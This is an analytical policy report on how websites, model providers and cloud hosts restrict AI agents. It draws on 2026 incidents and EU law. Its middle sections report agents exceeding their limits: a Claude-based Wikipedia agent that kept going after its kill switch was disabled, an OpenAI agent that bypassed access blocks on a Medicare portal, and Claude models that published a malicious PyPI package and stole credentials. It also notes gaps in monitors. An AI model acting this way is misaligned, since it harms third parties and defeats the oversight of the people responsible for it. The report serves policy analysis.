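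1. **Automated flag.** Software looks for signs of misuse in requests and replies. It may block a reply immediately. Anthropic tells users that a block doesn't by itself mean they have broken a rule.
2. **Human review.** Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes a combination of automated systems and human reviewers. The companies don't promise that a person will look at every flagged case.
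3. **Sanction.** Anthropic may warn a user, slow her access, suspend it or end it, and can do so on suspicion. Google notifies users when it confirms a violation, and repeated violations may lead it to restrict their AI products or their whole Google account.
4. **Appeal.** Google includes a link in the notice of restriction, and OpenAI also accepts appeals. The support pages in Anthropic's *Safeguards* cover warnings, appeals and identity verification.

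Companies can also approve a use in advance. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, where the same request might come from a defender or an attacker, and OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners. OpenAI used to rely much more on advance approval. According to its changelog, in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for a review of their applications, and about two weeks later it replaced registration with monitoring.

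Monitoring lets developers release agents without waiting, but some harm happens before the provider acts. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80–90% of the work. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them over a ten-day investigation and notified victims, but the attackers had already broken into a few targets.

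A provider may also fail to enforce its own rules. Davidson and colleagues cite xAI's Grok, which users had prompted to make at least 20,000 sexualised images of women and children since 25 December 2025. xAI prohibited the abuse of children and had threatened to suspend offenders, yet the images were still appearing in January.

When an agent provider rents its model from another company, closing the agent provider's account to stop one abuser would also cut off its other customers. To block only the abuser, OpenAI lets agent providers send a scrambled identifier for each user. Cloudflare's Hashed User ID lets websites block individual users in a similar way. OpenAI's method depends on agent providers assigning the identifiers honestly.

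Google's sanction is excessive in a different way. A Google account may hold a user's email and saved passwords as well as her AI subscription, so restricting the whole account for a breach of AI rules could lock her out of unrelated services.

### OpenClaw and flat-rate subscriptions

The best-known bans on agents in 2026 concerned money and computing capacity more than safety. OpenClaw is open-source software that runs an agent on the user's own computer, using a model the user chooses. The agent can execute commands and read files. Many people connected OpenClaw to their existing Google or Anthropic subscriptions, which cost much less than paying for each request.

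In February Google cut off people who used OpenClaw through Antigravity, its coding product. Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind blamed a massive increase in "malicious usage" that had degraded the service for others, according to VentureBeat. He conceded that some of these users hadn't known about the rule, and promised them a way to regain access.

A forum thread, *Explanation regarding the suspension of my account*, quotes a clause that prohibits OpenClaw by name. But "malicious" is an odd word for a subscriber who breaks the clause by accident and may only be asking for help with a program. In another thread, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a paying customer who had asked Google to restore access posted its reply. Google had found that using the account with OpenClaw "for testing purposes" broke its terms, and the suspension extended to a second Google coding tool. According to VentureBeat,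 several users wrote on X and Y Combinator's discussion boards that they had lost access to their Google accounts, while Google DeepMind maintained that it had cut access only to Antigravity.

Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw under its flat-rate plans on 4 April. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported that some users' costs could rise by up to 50 times. VentureBeat quoted Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, explaining that outside tools bypassed its caching and were "really hard for us to do sustainably".

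Caching matters because an agent's model processes the whole record of a task at every step. If a task has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the model processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens, although only 100,000 of them are new. If the provider caches the earlier text and reuses it at a tenth of the cost, the task costs the same as processing 345,000 uncached tokens, which is less than one-seventh of the original cost. Software that prevents this reuse can make the same task several times more expensive.

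The cost argument is therefore credible, but it doesn't explain why a provider needs to ban particular software. Anthropic or Google could limit how much computing each subscriber uses, charge the full cost of uncached requests, and let subscribers choose their own agents. Both companies also sell coding agents that compete for the same users. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had joined OpenAI about a week before Google acted. VentureBeat saw the timing as pointed, but it is weak evidence of motive because Google also had a real capacity problem.

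In May Anthropic moved towards a limit on cost, announcing that subscribers could use outside agents again with a separate monthly credit (Axios, *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*, 2026). OpenAI was meanwhile trying to attract the affected users to its coding agent, Codex. On 15 June Anthropic paused the change, so outside apps continued to draw on ordinary subscription limits (Anthropic, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*, 2026). In October it added monthly API credits to some plans.

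Subscribers had to follow at least four announcements in seven months to know whether their agents were allowed. They still have to work out which outside tools are authorised, because Anthropic's usage policy forbids unauthorised services that "route requests through consumer subscriptions".

One way to tell a commercial ban from a safety ban is to ask whether paying more would lift it. Anthropic let people keep using OpenClaw if they paid for each request, so its April ban was commercial. The ban on phishing sites is a safety ban, because no customer can pay for permission to run one. OpenAI's ban on using its models' output to train competing models is partly commercial and partly about safety. OpenAI argues that a model trained this way can acquire capabilities without the safeguards, which is a real danger. But the ban also protects OpenAI from cheaper rivals, and it applies to substitutes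 for its products whether or not they are dangerous.

### Cloud hosts

Cloud hosts have much shorter rules about conduct. Amazon Web Services' 2021 acceptable use policy forbids, among other things, fraud, spam, and violations of the security or availability of other systems. The ban on spam applies whether a person or an agent sends it. The policy does not expressly require customers to obey other websites' terms, so an airline would find it harder to use against a booking agent than against an attack on its servers.

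A host often learns of abuse when a victim reports the network address it came from and the time. The host then looks up which customer had that address then. AWS passes such reports to the customer and may block the server or suspend the account if it gets no answer within 24 hours. In an emergency it can act sooner. The customer is usually the agent provider, who has to work out which user's task caused the complaint.

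The clearest example of a cloud host's power is AWS's suspension of the social network Parler in January 2021, which predates today's agents. AWS had already sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. The suspension took the whole service offline, including the accounts of people who had posted nothing of the kind. A federal judge refused to order AWS to restore it. Parler returned about five weeks later with another host, which suggests that a service can recover from a severe ban by a single cloud company.

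Hosts commonly ask new customers for a name, a phone number and a payment card. These checks mainly establish that someone can pay, and a criminal may have a stolen card. Under a 2021 executive order, the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some foreign customers' training of large AI models. The department hadn't finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later. The proposed identity check would identify the company that rents a server, but not the thousands of people who might use an agent running on it.

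Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a cloud host must let people report illegal content and must give reasons when it suspends a customer over content that is illegal or breaks its terms, but it has no general duty to monitor what customers store. Edwards and colleagues think that generative AI models are unlikely to fall within the Act. If they are right, a business in Europe could be entitled to an explanation if its cloud host suspends its server but not if its model provider cuts off access.

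### Open-weight models and resold access

Users cut off by a model provider can switch to an open model. On 27 March 2026, as Anthropic was restricting OpenClaw, Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models, published *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026). It offered users two replacements for Claude: an open model on somebody else's servers, or one on their own hardware. Hugging Face earns money from the first option, so it had a financial reason to promote the switch.

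The hosted option replaces one gatekeeper with another, since the new host has its own terms and can close an account. If a user runs the model on her own computer, no provider can see her instructions or switch the model off. Some open models have licences that forbid harmful uses, as Stable Diffusion's did when Edwards and colleagues read it. A developer could sue someone who broke the licence, but would first have to discover the breach. DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, which imposes no such restrictions, so the rules for DeepSeek's online service don't apply to people who run R1 themselves.

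An agent on a home computer still has to get past the airline's filter and the bank's fraud checks. The model provider's rules matter most for harms that no other platform is well placed to notice, such as planning an attack or writing malicious code. These are also the tasks where an attacker gains most from a model without supervision.

Illicitly resold access also weakens providers' rules. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were using such access, along with cheap open models. The provider still sees the requests, but they come from the reseller's account, so it may not know who is behind them. If it closes that account, the reseller's customers can look for another seller.

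Anthropic and OpenAI, the leading American providers, both prohibit unauthorised resale of access to their models. Since 20 November, OpenAI has required its approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, but not for ordinary apps that have a model built in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also clarified which people and businesses its regional restrictions cover. Those restrictions may create some demand for resold access.

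OpenAI's approval rule gives it a clear reason to cut off unapproved resellers, but criminals won't apply for approval. The companies most likely to apply are legitimate intermediaries that let developers reach many models through a single account. OpenAI's policy gives no criteria or deadline for reviewing applications. If OpenAI rejected one of these intermediaries, the intermediary's customers would find it harder to switch between providers and would lose more if a provider banned their agent.

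## Whether platform rules control what agents do

A website can refuse an agent, and a model provider can leave it without a model. These powers give platforms control over agents in general only if four premises hold:

1. Agents must use platforms to act.
2. Platforms can tell agents apart from people and from each other.
3. Platforms' rules target harm.
4. Agents, or the people behind them, change their behaviour after a refusal or a ban.

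A rule about agents prevents a harmful act only if every premise holds for that act, so small gaps in each premise can combine into a large one. Suppose 95% of harmful acts go through a platform, platforms recognise the agent in 60% of those, they have a suitable rule for 80% of the acts they recognise, and enforcement works 70% of the time. Platforms would then prevent about 32% of harmful acts (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7). These percentages are only illustrative, but incidents from 2026 give some idea of where the real gaps are.

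| Incident | Rule or barrier | Who noticed | Time to notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TomWikiAssist writes Wikipedia articles | Ban on AI-generated articles | Volunteer editors | Under a week |
| OpenAI agent enters a Medicare portal | The portal's access blocks | OpenAI | Up to 54 days |
| Claude uploads a malicious package | The repository's sign-up checks and malware removal | The repository's own software | About an hour |
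| Claude enters other organisations' systems | Passwords and other basic security | Anthropic | About seven months in the longest case |

### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia. The account belonged to an AI agent run by a technology executive, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reported that the agent's new articles included "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight".

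Wikipedia's volunteers write its rules, one of which prohibited using AI to generate new articles from scratch. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of a case involving an AI agent. On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles recognised the agent's writing as AI-generated. The agent then disclosed that it was built with Anthropic's Claude and ran on OpenClaw. An editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, the agent stopped posting, and another editor blocked the account.

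Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk pages. About a week later, the agent used its page to answer an editor's question and volunteered its operator's name. An editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. The code's public history showed that the operator had changed the agent's software between the two attempts. The agent then wrote a conduct complaint against the editor and lost access to its talk page too. It continued posting on a blog and on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents.

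The block stopped the account's edits, which was its main purpose. But the operator disabled the kill switch, and the agent went elsewhere in response to the block.

The incident also showed that the rule covered new articles but not AI-written changes to existing ones. Some editors thought an older rule against "bot-like editing" would cover agents, but others pointed out that an agent can edit as slowly as a person. Wikipedia later adopted a broader guideline that lets editors use language models to refine their own writing if they review the changes, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

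### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia.

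There the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks.

Terms of service did very little to control the agent in this case. The agent had no account that the agency could suspend. OpenAI's usage policies forbid breaking into other people's systems, but they are terms for its customers. OpenAI could normally have cut the agent off, but it was running this one itself, without the safeguards of its public models.

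OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response. It also promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The company made those commitments after public and political pressure, not after a platform penalised it.

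### Claude's tests on real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that the company found in the records of 141,006 tests. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in records that this search had missed. In each case, Anthropic told a Claude model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic also told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

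In one test, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's employees to install a Python package that didn't exist. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to pay for a number, including looking for cryptocurrency. When these failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened the account and published the package.

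PyPI's security software removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

The other victims' defences were less effective. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. When Anthropic published its July report, it had managed to contact two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

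At first Anthropic considered these cases closer to operational failures than to model failures. It revised that view in a September assessment, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence, the closest thing here to an experiment on whether refusal works. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the evidence included clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated version of its test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

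These rates are weak evidence of how an ordinary shopping agent would behave, because Anthropic had told the models to attack something and had removed the usual safeguards. But they suggest a clear notice from a website could influence some models, and that the choice of model may matter more than the notice.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection doesn't explain every case.

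### The premises against the evidence

Agents need platforms for most of what they do. TomWikiAssist could not edit without an account once Wikipedia had blocked it, and Mythos 5 could not publish its package without one. But an agent often doesn't need one particular platform. Mythos 5 got around the demand for a phone number by finding another email service, and OpenAI's agent went to a different agency's website. A traveller who wants a seat on United must satisfy every platform the booking goes through, including the strictest, while an attacker who needs any working email address only has to find the most lenient provider. Open-weight models and resold access give attackers a similar choice of model.

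Platforms can recognise agents only some of the time. Wikipedia's volunteers recognised TomWikiAssist by its prose, but a later model's prose might not be recognisable. PyPI didn't need to know whether a person or an agent had written the package, because its software could scan for malicious code. A platform that can recognise a harmful act doesn't have to identify agents first, but that won't help much in a shop, where an unauthorised purchase may look exactly like an authorised one.

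The rules also differ in how closely they target harm. A ban on malware targets it directly. eBay's ban on unapproved agents is much broader, since it covers an agent that compiles a daily list of watches as well as one that places an order nobody reviewed. Wikipedia's rule falls in between because it prohibits a method of writing, but volunteers have to check the results. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, told Reporters' Lab that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". Pattison and colleagues, who generally want platforms to justify restrictions by concrete harm, consider Wikipedia's treatment of TomWikiAssist compatible with that principle, noting that hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the reviewers.

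The idea that a refusal changes an agent's behaviour has the least support. In all three sets of incidents, agents that met an obstacle looked for a way around it. In the robots.txt experiment, compliance also fell as the requests became stricter. Developers partly want this persistence, because an agent that gave up at the first error message would be useless. But a model may then treat a refusal as a technical problem to solve, unless it recognises that the refusal means it lacks permission.

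People and companies have more to lose than agents, including accounts, money and reputations, and they can change what their agents do. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet. A platform's sanction can produce a similar response only if the platform can find the person or company responsible.

### Rules that reward concealment

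A site can enforce a rule about agents only against the agents it recognises. The easiest to recognise are those that identify themselves, so a ban may mainly affect these agents and give others a reason not to identify themselves.

Disclosure can make an agent easier to stop. Volunteers had already flagged TomWikiAssist's articles, but the disclosure named its model, so editors knew which kill switch to use. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which used residential proxies (connections that make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes) and ignored warnings. Wikipedia blocked that account as well. Both accounts are known because editors caught them, so they provide little evidence of how many other agents went unnoticed.

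A provider has an incentive to hide its agent if hiding it is worth more on average than identifying it. Let *V* be the value of a completed task, *s* the chance that a site admits the agent if it identifies itself, *u* the chance that the agent gets through unrecognised if it hides, and *L* the provider's loss if the site catches it hiding. Identifying the agent is worth *sV* on average, and hiding it is worth *uV* − (1 − *u*)*L*.

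Suppose a task is worth $2, getting caught costs the provider $1, and a hidden agent gets through 60% of the time:

| Site's policy | Chance for an identified agent | Value of identifying | Value of hiding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses all agents | 0% | $0 | $0.80 |
| Ignores identity | 60% | $1.20 | $0.80 |
| Welcomes identified agents | 95% | $1.90 | $0.80 |

At the site that refuses all agents, a provider does better by hiding its agent. The site could change that by catching more than two-thirds of hidden agents or by raising the provider's loss above $3. Raising the loss is hard because the provider decides whether the agent identifies itself, but the usual sanction is to suspend the user's account, and the provider may lose almost nothing when that happens.

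Supporters of signed identity reasonably reply that if sites reward signatures with easier access, honest providers will sign and concealment will become a warning sign. Pattison and colleagues go further and make identification a condition of access because, they argue, platforms can't be expected to honour a user's delegation if they can't verify the agent. But they pair this condition with a strong presumption that platforms should admit agents that identify themselves. Without that presumption, a provider can sign every request and still get the treatment described in the first row of the table.

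A provider could settle much of this with an experiment. It would give the same agent the same tasks, choose at random whether the agent signs its requests, and compare how often it finishes. If 70% of unsigned tasks and 80% of signed ones succeed, the provider would need about 290 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It should spread the tasks over many sites, since results from a single site would mostly reflect that site's policy. If the agent finishes more often when it signs, the reply is right for those sites, and if it finishes less often, signing puts it at a disadvantage there.

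Data on agent traffic before and after a ban would also help. Suppose a ban cuts a shop's daily visits from agents that identify themselves from 1,000 to 100, while a classifier that recognises agents by their behaviour finds that hidden visits have risen from 200 to 800. About 600 of the 900 lost visits have probably been replaced by visits from agents that hide their identity. The ban would have cut total agent traffic by a quarter, although counting only identified agents would suggest 90% compliance. Agent providers and content delivery networks are best placed to collect these data, but the classifiers would have to be accurate on agents that were not in their training data.

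### Harm across many sites

Platforms are best at stopping harm to themselves, because they can see it, they write the rules against it, and they have a reason to enforce those rules. Wikipedia's editors can see a bad article, and an online shop can see an overloaded server or a series of fake accounts.

Other harms are too small for any one site to notice. Suppose an agent makes a false refund claim for $40 at each of 500 shops. It takes $20,000, but each shop sees only one plausible claim from one customer, so neither a rule against repeated claims nor a rate limit would stop it.

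The internal research model in Anthropic's tests scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one. Most would have received only a brief probe, which is common on the internet. Mythos 5's attack involved several organizations, none of which could easily have put the steps together. An email service saw a new account, PyPI saw a new package, and the security company saw its scanner install what looked like ordinary software.

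A site may have trouble tracing an agent even after a public warning. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated its sites after OpenAI's disclosures, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). In October the foundation reported unapproved edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It could say only that it believed OpenAI had run the agents. The edits were on pages that general readers don't see, so the volunteers who caught TomWikiAssist had less reason to look there. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems in Australia were also potentially compromised.

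Some companies can see activity across multiple sites, but each sees only part of it. A content delivery network can connect visits to many of its customers' sites, but it can't determine that a refund claim is false. A card network can see the refunds but not the instruction that led to them. The model provider can see the most, but only if the agent uses its hosted model and someone reviews the activity.

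OpenAI and Anthropic had full records of their agents' work and still took weeks or months to notice. Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, so a live monitor would have had time to intervene. In later tests, Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But another monitor, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

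Platforms also have no general duty to protect each other. Terms of service give a shop rights against its own customers but usually give third parties none. A shop that discovers a false claim can close the customer's account without warning other shops. It may prefer to stay silent because the accusation could be wrong and sharing customers' data could break privacy law. A shared blocklist would help against the 500 claims, but one mistaken entry could shut an innocent user out of hundreds of shops.

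### What reporting and liability rules add

Public law can require the company best placed to see what an agent does to report incidents, and can specify what it must report, to whom and how soon. The Medicare breach shows why each of these requirements matters. OpenAI chose when to tell the agency, and its email went to an inbox for public tip-offs. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator.

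Only days before it sent that email, OpenAI had confirmed an earlier incident involving a German wiki and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* notes that the company spoke publicly only after a Reuters story. By then it had known about the Medicare breach for more than three weeks. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI has signed an EU code that sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event.

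If OpenAI had been required to report within five days of recording the breach, Services Australia would have heard by about 17 August instead of 10 September. That deadline alone would have cut only 24 of the 83 days between the breach and the email, because most of the rest passed before OpenAI recorded the incident. Anthropic notified the victims it could reach four days after starting its July search, but the earliest of those incidents dated from April.

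A reporting rule therefore also needs a duty to monitor. If the deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, a company that doesn't search has nothing to report. The selection problem thus applies to AI developers as well as agents. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted criticism partly because they searched their records and published what they found.

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm even when no one has set a specific rule. It can also protect people who have no contract with the agent's provider, such as the owners of the 15 systems that ran the PyPI package. Providers' terms usually make the user responsible for what an agent does, but these tests had no outside user.

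Existing law may not fit such cases well. Computer-crime statutes generally require intentional or knowing access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the agent to enter the Medicare portal. A nonprofit has raised a related question in a lawsuit, covered by Bot Mutiny, arguing that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents broke California's hacking law. A negligence claim would depend instead on whether the company took reasonable care, for example by checking that a test environment was sealed. The victim would still have to prove that the company owed it that care and that it had suffered a loss the law compensates.

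Private lawsuits also work poorly for the 500 shops, since none would hire a lawyer over a $40 loss. A regulator could add up the losses and act for all of them, if it could identify who ran the agent. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. In the meantime, OpenAI's Jason Kwon has had to answer questions from a parliamentary committee, where he apologised and described new internal measures, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

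## To whom platforms answer for their rules

Regulators and courts can hold an AI company responsible when its agent breaks into a website, but it is much less clear who can hold a website responsible for blocking an agent that has done nothing wrong. For example, the eBay user whose watch digest from Muse stopped working couldn't find out whether the agent had broken a rule, or which one.

Accountability for a rule breaks down into six checks:

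1. Published rules: could the user or the agent provider have read the rule beforehand?
2. Notice: does the platform tell them it has blocked the agent, or does the page just fail to load?
3. Reasons: does the platform name the rule and the conduct that broke it?
4. Appeal: can they ask someone with the power to reverse the decision to look at it again?
5. Equal treatment: does the platform hold its own agent and its partners' agents to the same rule?
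6. Outside review: can a court, a regulator or another independent body overturn the decision?

A user can't appeal a block she doesn't know about, and without reasons she mostly has to guess what to argue. Equal treatment needs a separate check, because a platform can publish, announce and explain a rule that exists to favour its own product.

### Three decisions

| Check | eBay stops serving listings to Muse | Cloudflare classes some of Perplexity's traffic as stealth crawling | Google cuts off subscribers who used OpenClaw |
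| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, though some users hadn't known |
| Notice | None that the user reported | Public announcement | Some users reported no warning |
| Reasons | General remarks to the press | Detailed account of a test | Short reply to a user who asked |
| Appeal | None reported | None reported; Perplexity replied in public | Google promised a way back |
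| Equal treatment | Google's shopping bot may visit cart pages | ChatGPT took the same test and passed | Google's own coding agent kept working |
| Outside review | Only a lawsuit or a regulator | Only a lawsuit or a regulator | Only a lawsuit or a regulator |

Cloudflare explained its reasons best. Its engineers described how they had tested Perplexity, so the company could dispute specific claims, such as how much of the traffic came from Perplexity. But Perplexity is well known and could expect the press to report its reply.

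A traveller whose agent is blocked by a Cloudflare filter gets much less. She or her agent typically sees a page saying that a security service has blocked the visit, with a few possible causes, a reference code and a suggestion to email the site's owner. The owner can look up the code and change the filter's settings for that one site. But if Cloudflare has misclassified the agent, the traveller would have to persuade the owner of every other site that relies on the same classification to do the same.

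Google's subscribers at least had a contract with the company that blocked them, so one who disagreed with the decision could sue. But few people would hire a lawyer over a monthly subscription, and Google itself wrote the clause, detected the breach and decided who could return.

### Platforms with agents of their own

Williams-Sonoma's ban applies to all its brands, including Pottery Barn, KQED reported. A customer who wants help choosing a pan may therefore be able to ask only the company's own agent, Olive. An outside agent might tell her that another shop sells the same pan for $30 less, but Williams-Sonoma has no commercial reason to have Olive do that.

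Amazon's Buy for Me creates a sharper conflict because it sends Amazon's agent into other companies' shops. In January 2026, small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products through the programme without asking. Amazon replied that they could opt out. Yet when Amazon blocked Muse, it argued that services like Muse should respect a business's decision whether to take part. Amazon therefore expects other companies' agents to get permission first, but lets its own agent proceed until a shop objects.

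Meta wants Amazon to admit Muse, but in October 2025 it banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, where it offers Meta AI.

Platforms have good arguments for preferring their own agents. A shop can test its own agent before release, read its logs after a mistake and correct the fault the same day. It doesn't have to give a customer's password to another company, and it can be fairly sure that its agent isn't working for a thief. When an outside agent buys the wrong television, as agents often did in Visa's tests, the customer calls the shop, which pays for the return.

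These arguments support stricter conditions for outside agents, but they don't obviously justify excluding all such agents, and they hardly apply to an agent that only reads listings.

### Telling a reason from a pretext

Pattison and colleagues borrow a three-part test from constitutional law. A restriction should advance its stated aim and be the mildest restriction that would do so, and its drawbacks should not outweigh its benefits. They accept evidence from past incidents or safety tests, but not speculation about what agents might do. They also reject restrictions that protect a platform's competitive position or stop customers from moving their data elsewhere.

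The second part is the most useful for exposing a pretext, because an outsider can often think of a milder rule. Suppose a shop bans outside agents to prevent fraud. Without the ban, 200 out of 10,000 orders by agents would end in a dispute. Requiring customers to confirm each order on their phones would reduce that to 60. Compared with this milder rule, the ban prevents 60 more disputes but turns away 9,940 good orders.

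If a dispute costs the shop $50 and a good order earns it $5, the ban saves $3,000 and gives up as much as $49,700. The loss would be smaller if customers the shop turned away placed the order themselves, as many would. If more than 94% of them did, the ban would save the shop money. If far fewer did, a shop that chose the ban would probably have a motive besides preventing fraud. The shop can estimate the share who would reorder and an outsider usually can't, so an effective review needs access to the shop's records.

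The law firm Hogan Lovells advises platforms to be ready to show that any limits on access are justified, proportionate and "well documented" (*AI agents under antitrust and consumer protection*, 2026). That is sound advice, but a platform can commission a security report after deciding to exclude a rival. Incident records from before the decision are better evidence than such a report, as is the platform's treatment of its own agent when that agent poses the same risk.

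FBT Gibbons, another law firm, points out that rules requiring agents to identify themselves can promote safety or discriminate against competitors, depending on how the platform applies them. It recommends objective criteria and penalties that fit the breach. Whoever controls an approved list of signed agents could also use it to discriminate against competitors.

### Reasons and complaints under EU law

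The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers several of the six checks. Companies that carry, cache or host other people's information, including content delivery networks, must explain in their terms how they restrict what users provide, and must apply those restrictions objectively and proportionately. All hosting services, including cloud hosts, must give reasons when they suspend a customer over content or remove the content.

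Online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, have further duties unless they are small. They must let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and they may not leave decisions on those complaints entirely to software. A user who still disagrees can go to a certified dispute body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform.

Whether the user of a blocked agent can invoke these rights depends on what the agent was doing. If a woman in Munich has an agent write an eBay listing for her watch and eBay removes the listing, eBay owes her reasons and a way to complain, because she provided the listing. If the agent only reads other people's listings and eBay blocks it, the duty to give reasons probably doesn't apply, because she has provided nothing for eBay to remove.

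If eBay suspends a user for what her agent posted, she can demand reasons under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). If it suspends her only for using an agent, eBay could argue that the DSA doesn't require it to give reasons, because the decision had nothing to do with information she provided. She could still rely on her contract and ordinary consumer law. A shop that sells only its own goods would have even fewer duties to her under the DSA, because it hosts little besides customers' reviews.

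The DSA offers still less certainty to someone whose account a model provider closes. The European Commission is assessing whether ChatGPT's search feature, with about 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, makes it a very large search engine. Italian regulators disagree about whether the DSA covers AI services with search. Hogan Lovells reports that the communications authority thought it did. The competition authority rejected this view in cases about DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI, because users could choose whether to turn search on. Even if the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, its main new duties would concern risks to society, not reasons for closing an account.

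Business users have had stronger protection. The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation, in force since 2020, requires platforms to give at least 15 days' notice of new terms, and 30 days' notice with reasons before ending service to a business. FBT Gibbons notes that changes made without the required notice are void and that the United States has nothing comparable. But the regulation protects only businesses that sell to consumers through a platform, such as a shop on Amazon. It doesn't cover Amazon's customers, and it probably doesn't cover a provider whose agent only visits the site. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation.

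EU law is in some ways clearer about agents' duties to other people. Under draft guidelines for the AI Act, an agent should disclose that it is an AI whenever it is likely to deal with a person, for example by labelling an email it sends.

### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes fixed duties on a few very large companies, which the Commission designates as gatekeepers for particular services. Amazon is a gatekeeper for its marketplace and Meta for WhatsApp, but Williams-Sonoma is far too small to be designated.

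A gatekeeper must give a user, or a company she authorises, continuous access to the data she provides or generates on its service. An Amazon customer in Europe could therefore let an agent provider read her order history. But the duty covers only data, so it doesn't let the agent buy anything.

The DMA also lists "virtual assistants" among the services it can regulate. The definition covers software that takes a request and gives access to other services, as Siri does. Hogan Lovells says this definition is arguably too narrow for today's agents. The Commission is monitoring AI services to decide whether to designate some as virtual assistants or add a new category. Designation would put duties on the largest agent providers, but it would not require shops to admit agents.

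Google must share certain search data with competing search engines, and the Commission has already found that companies whose chatbots have search functions can qualify to receive it. The data could help a company build a better agent, but it would not get the agent past a shop's filter.

### WhatsApp's ban on rival assistants

European regulators have intervened most forcefully over WhatsApp. Many companies use its business API to message customers, and some AI companies used it to offer assistants such as ChatGPT inside the app. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms to exclude AI providers whose main offering was an assistant. The exclusion applied immediately to new providers, while those already on WhatsApp had until 15 January 2026, according to the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) and its November decision to widen the case.

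Meta's rule would have done fairly well on some of the six checks. Meta published it, gave existing providers three months' notice and offered a reason. According to RTTNews' *Italy orders Meta to suspend WhatsApp policy blocking third party AI chatbots*, Meta argued that it had never meant the API for distributing chatbots, and that people could reach them through apps and websites. Businesses could still use AI for customer support, but Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp.

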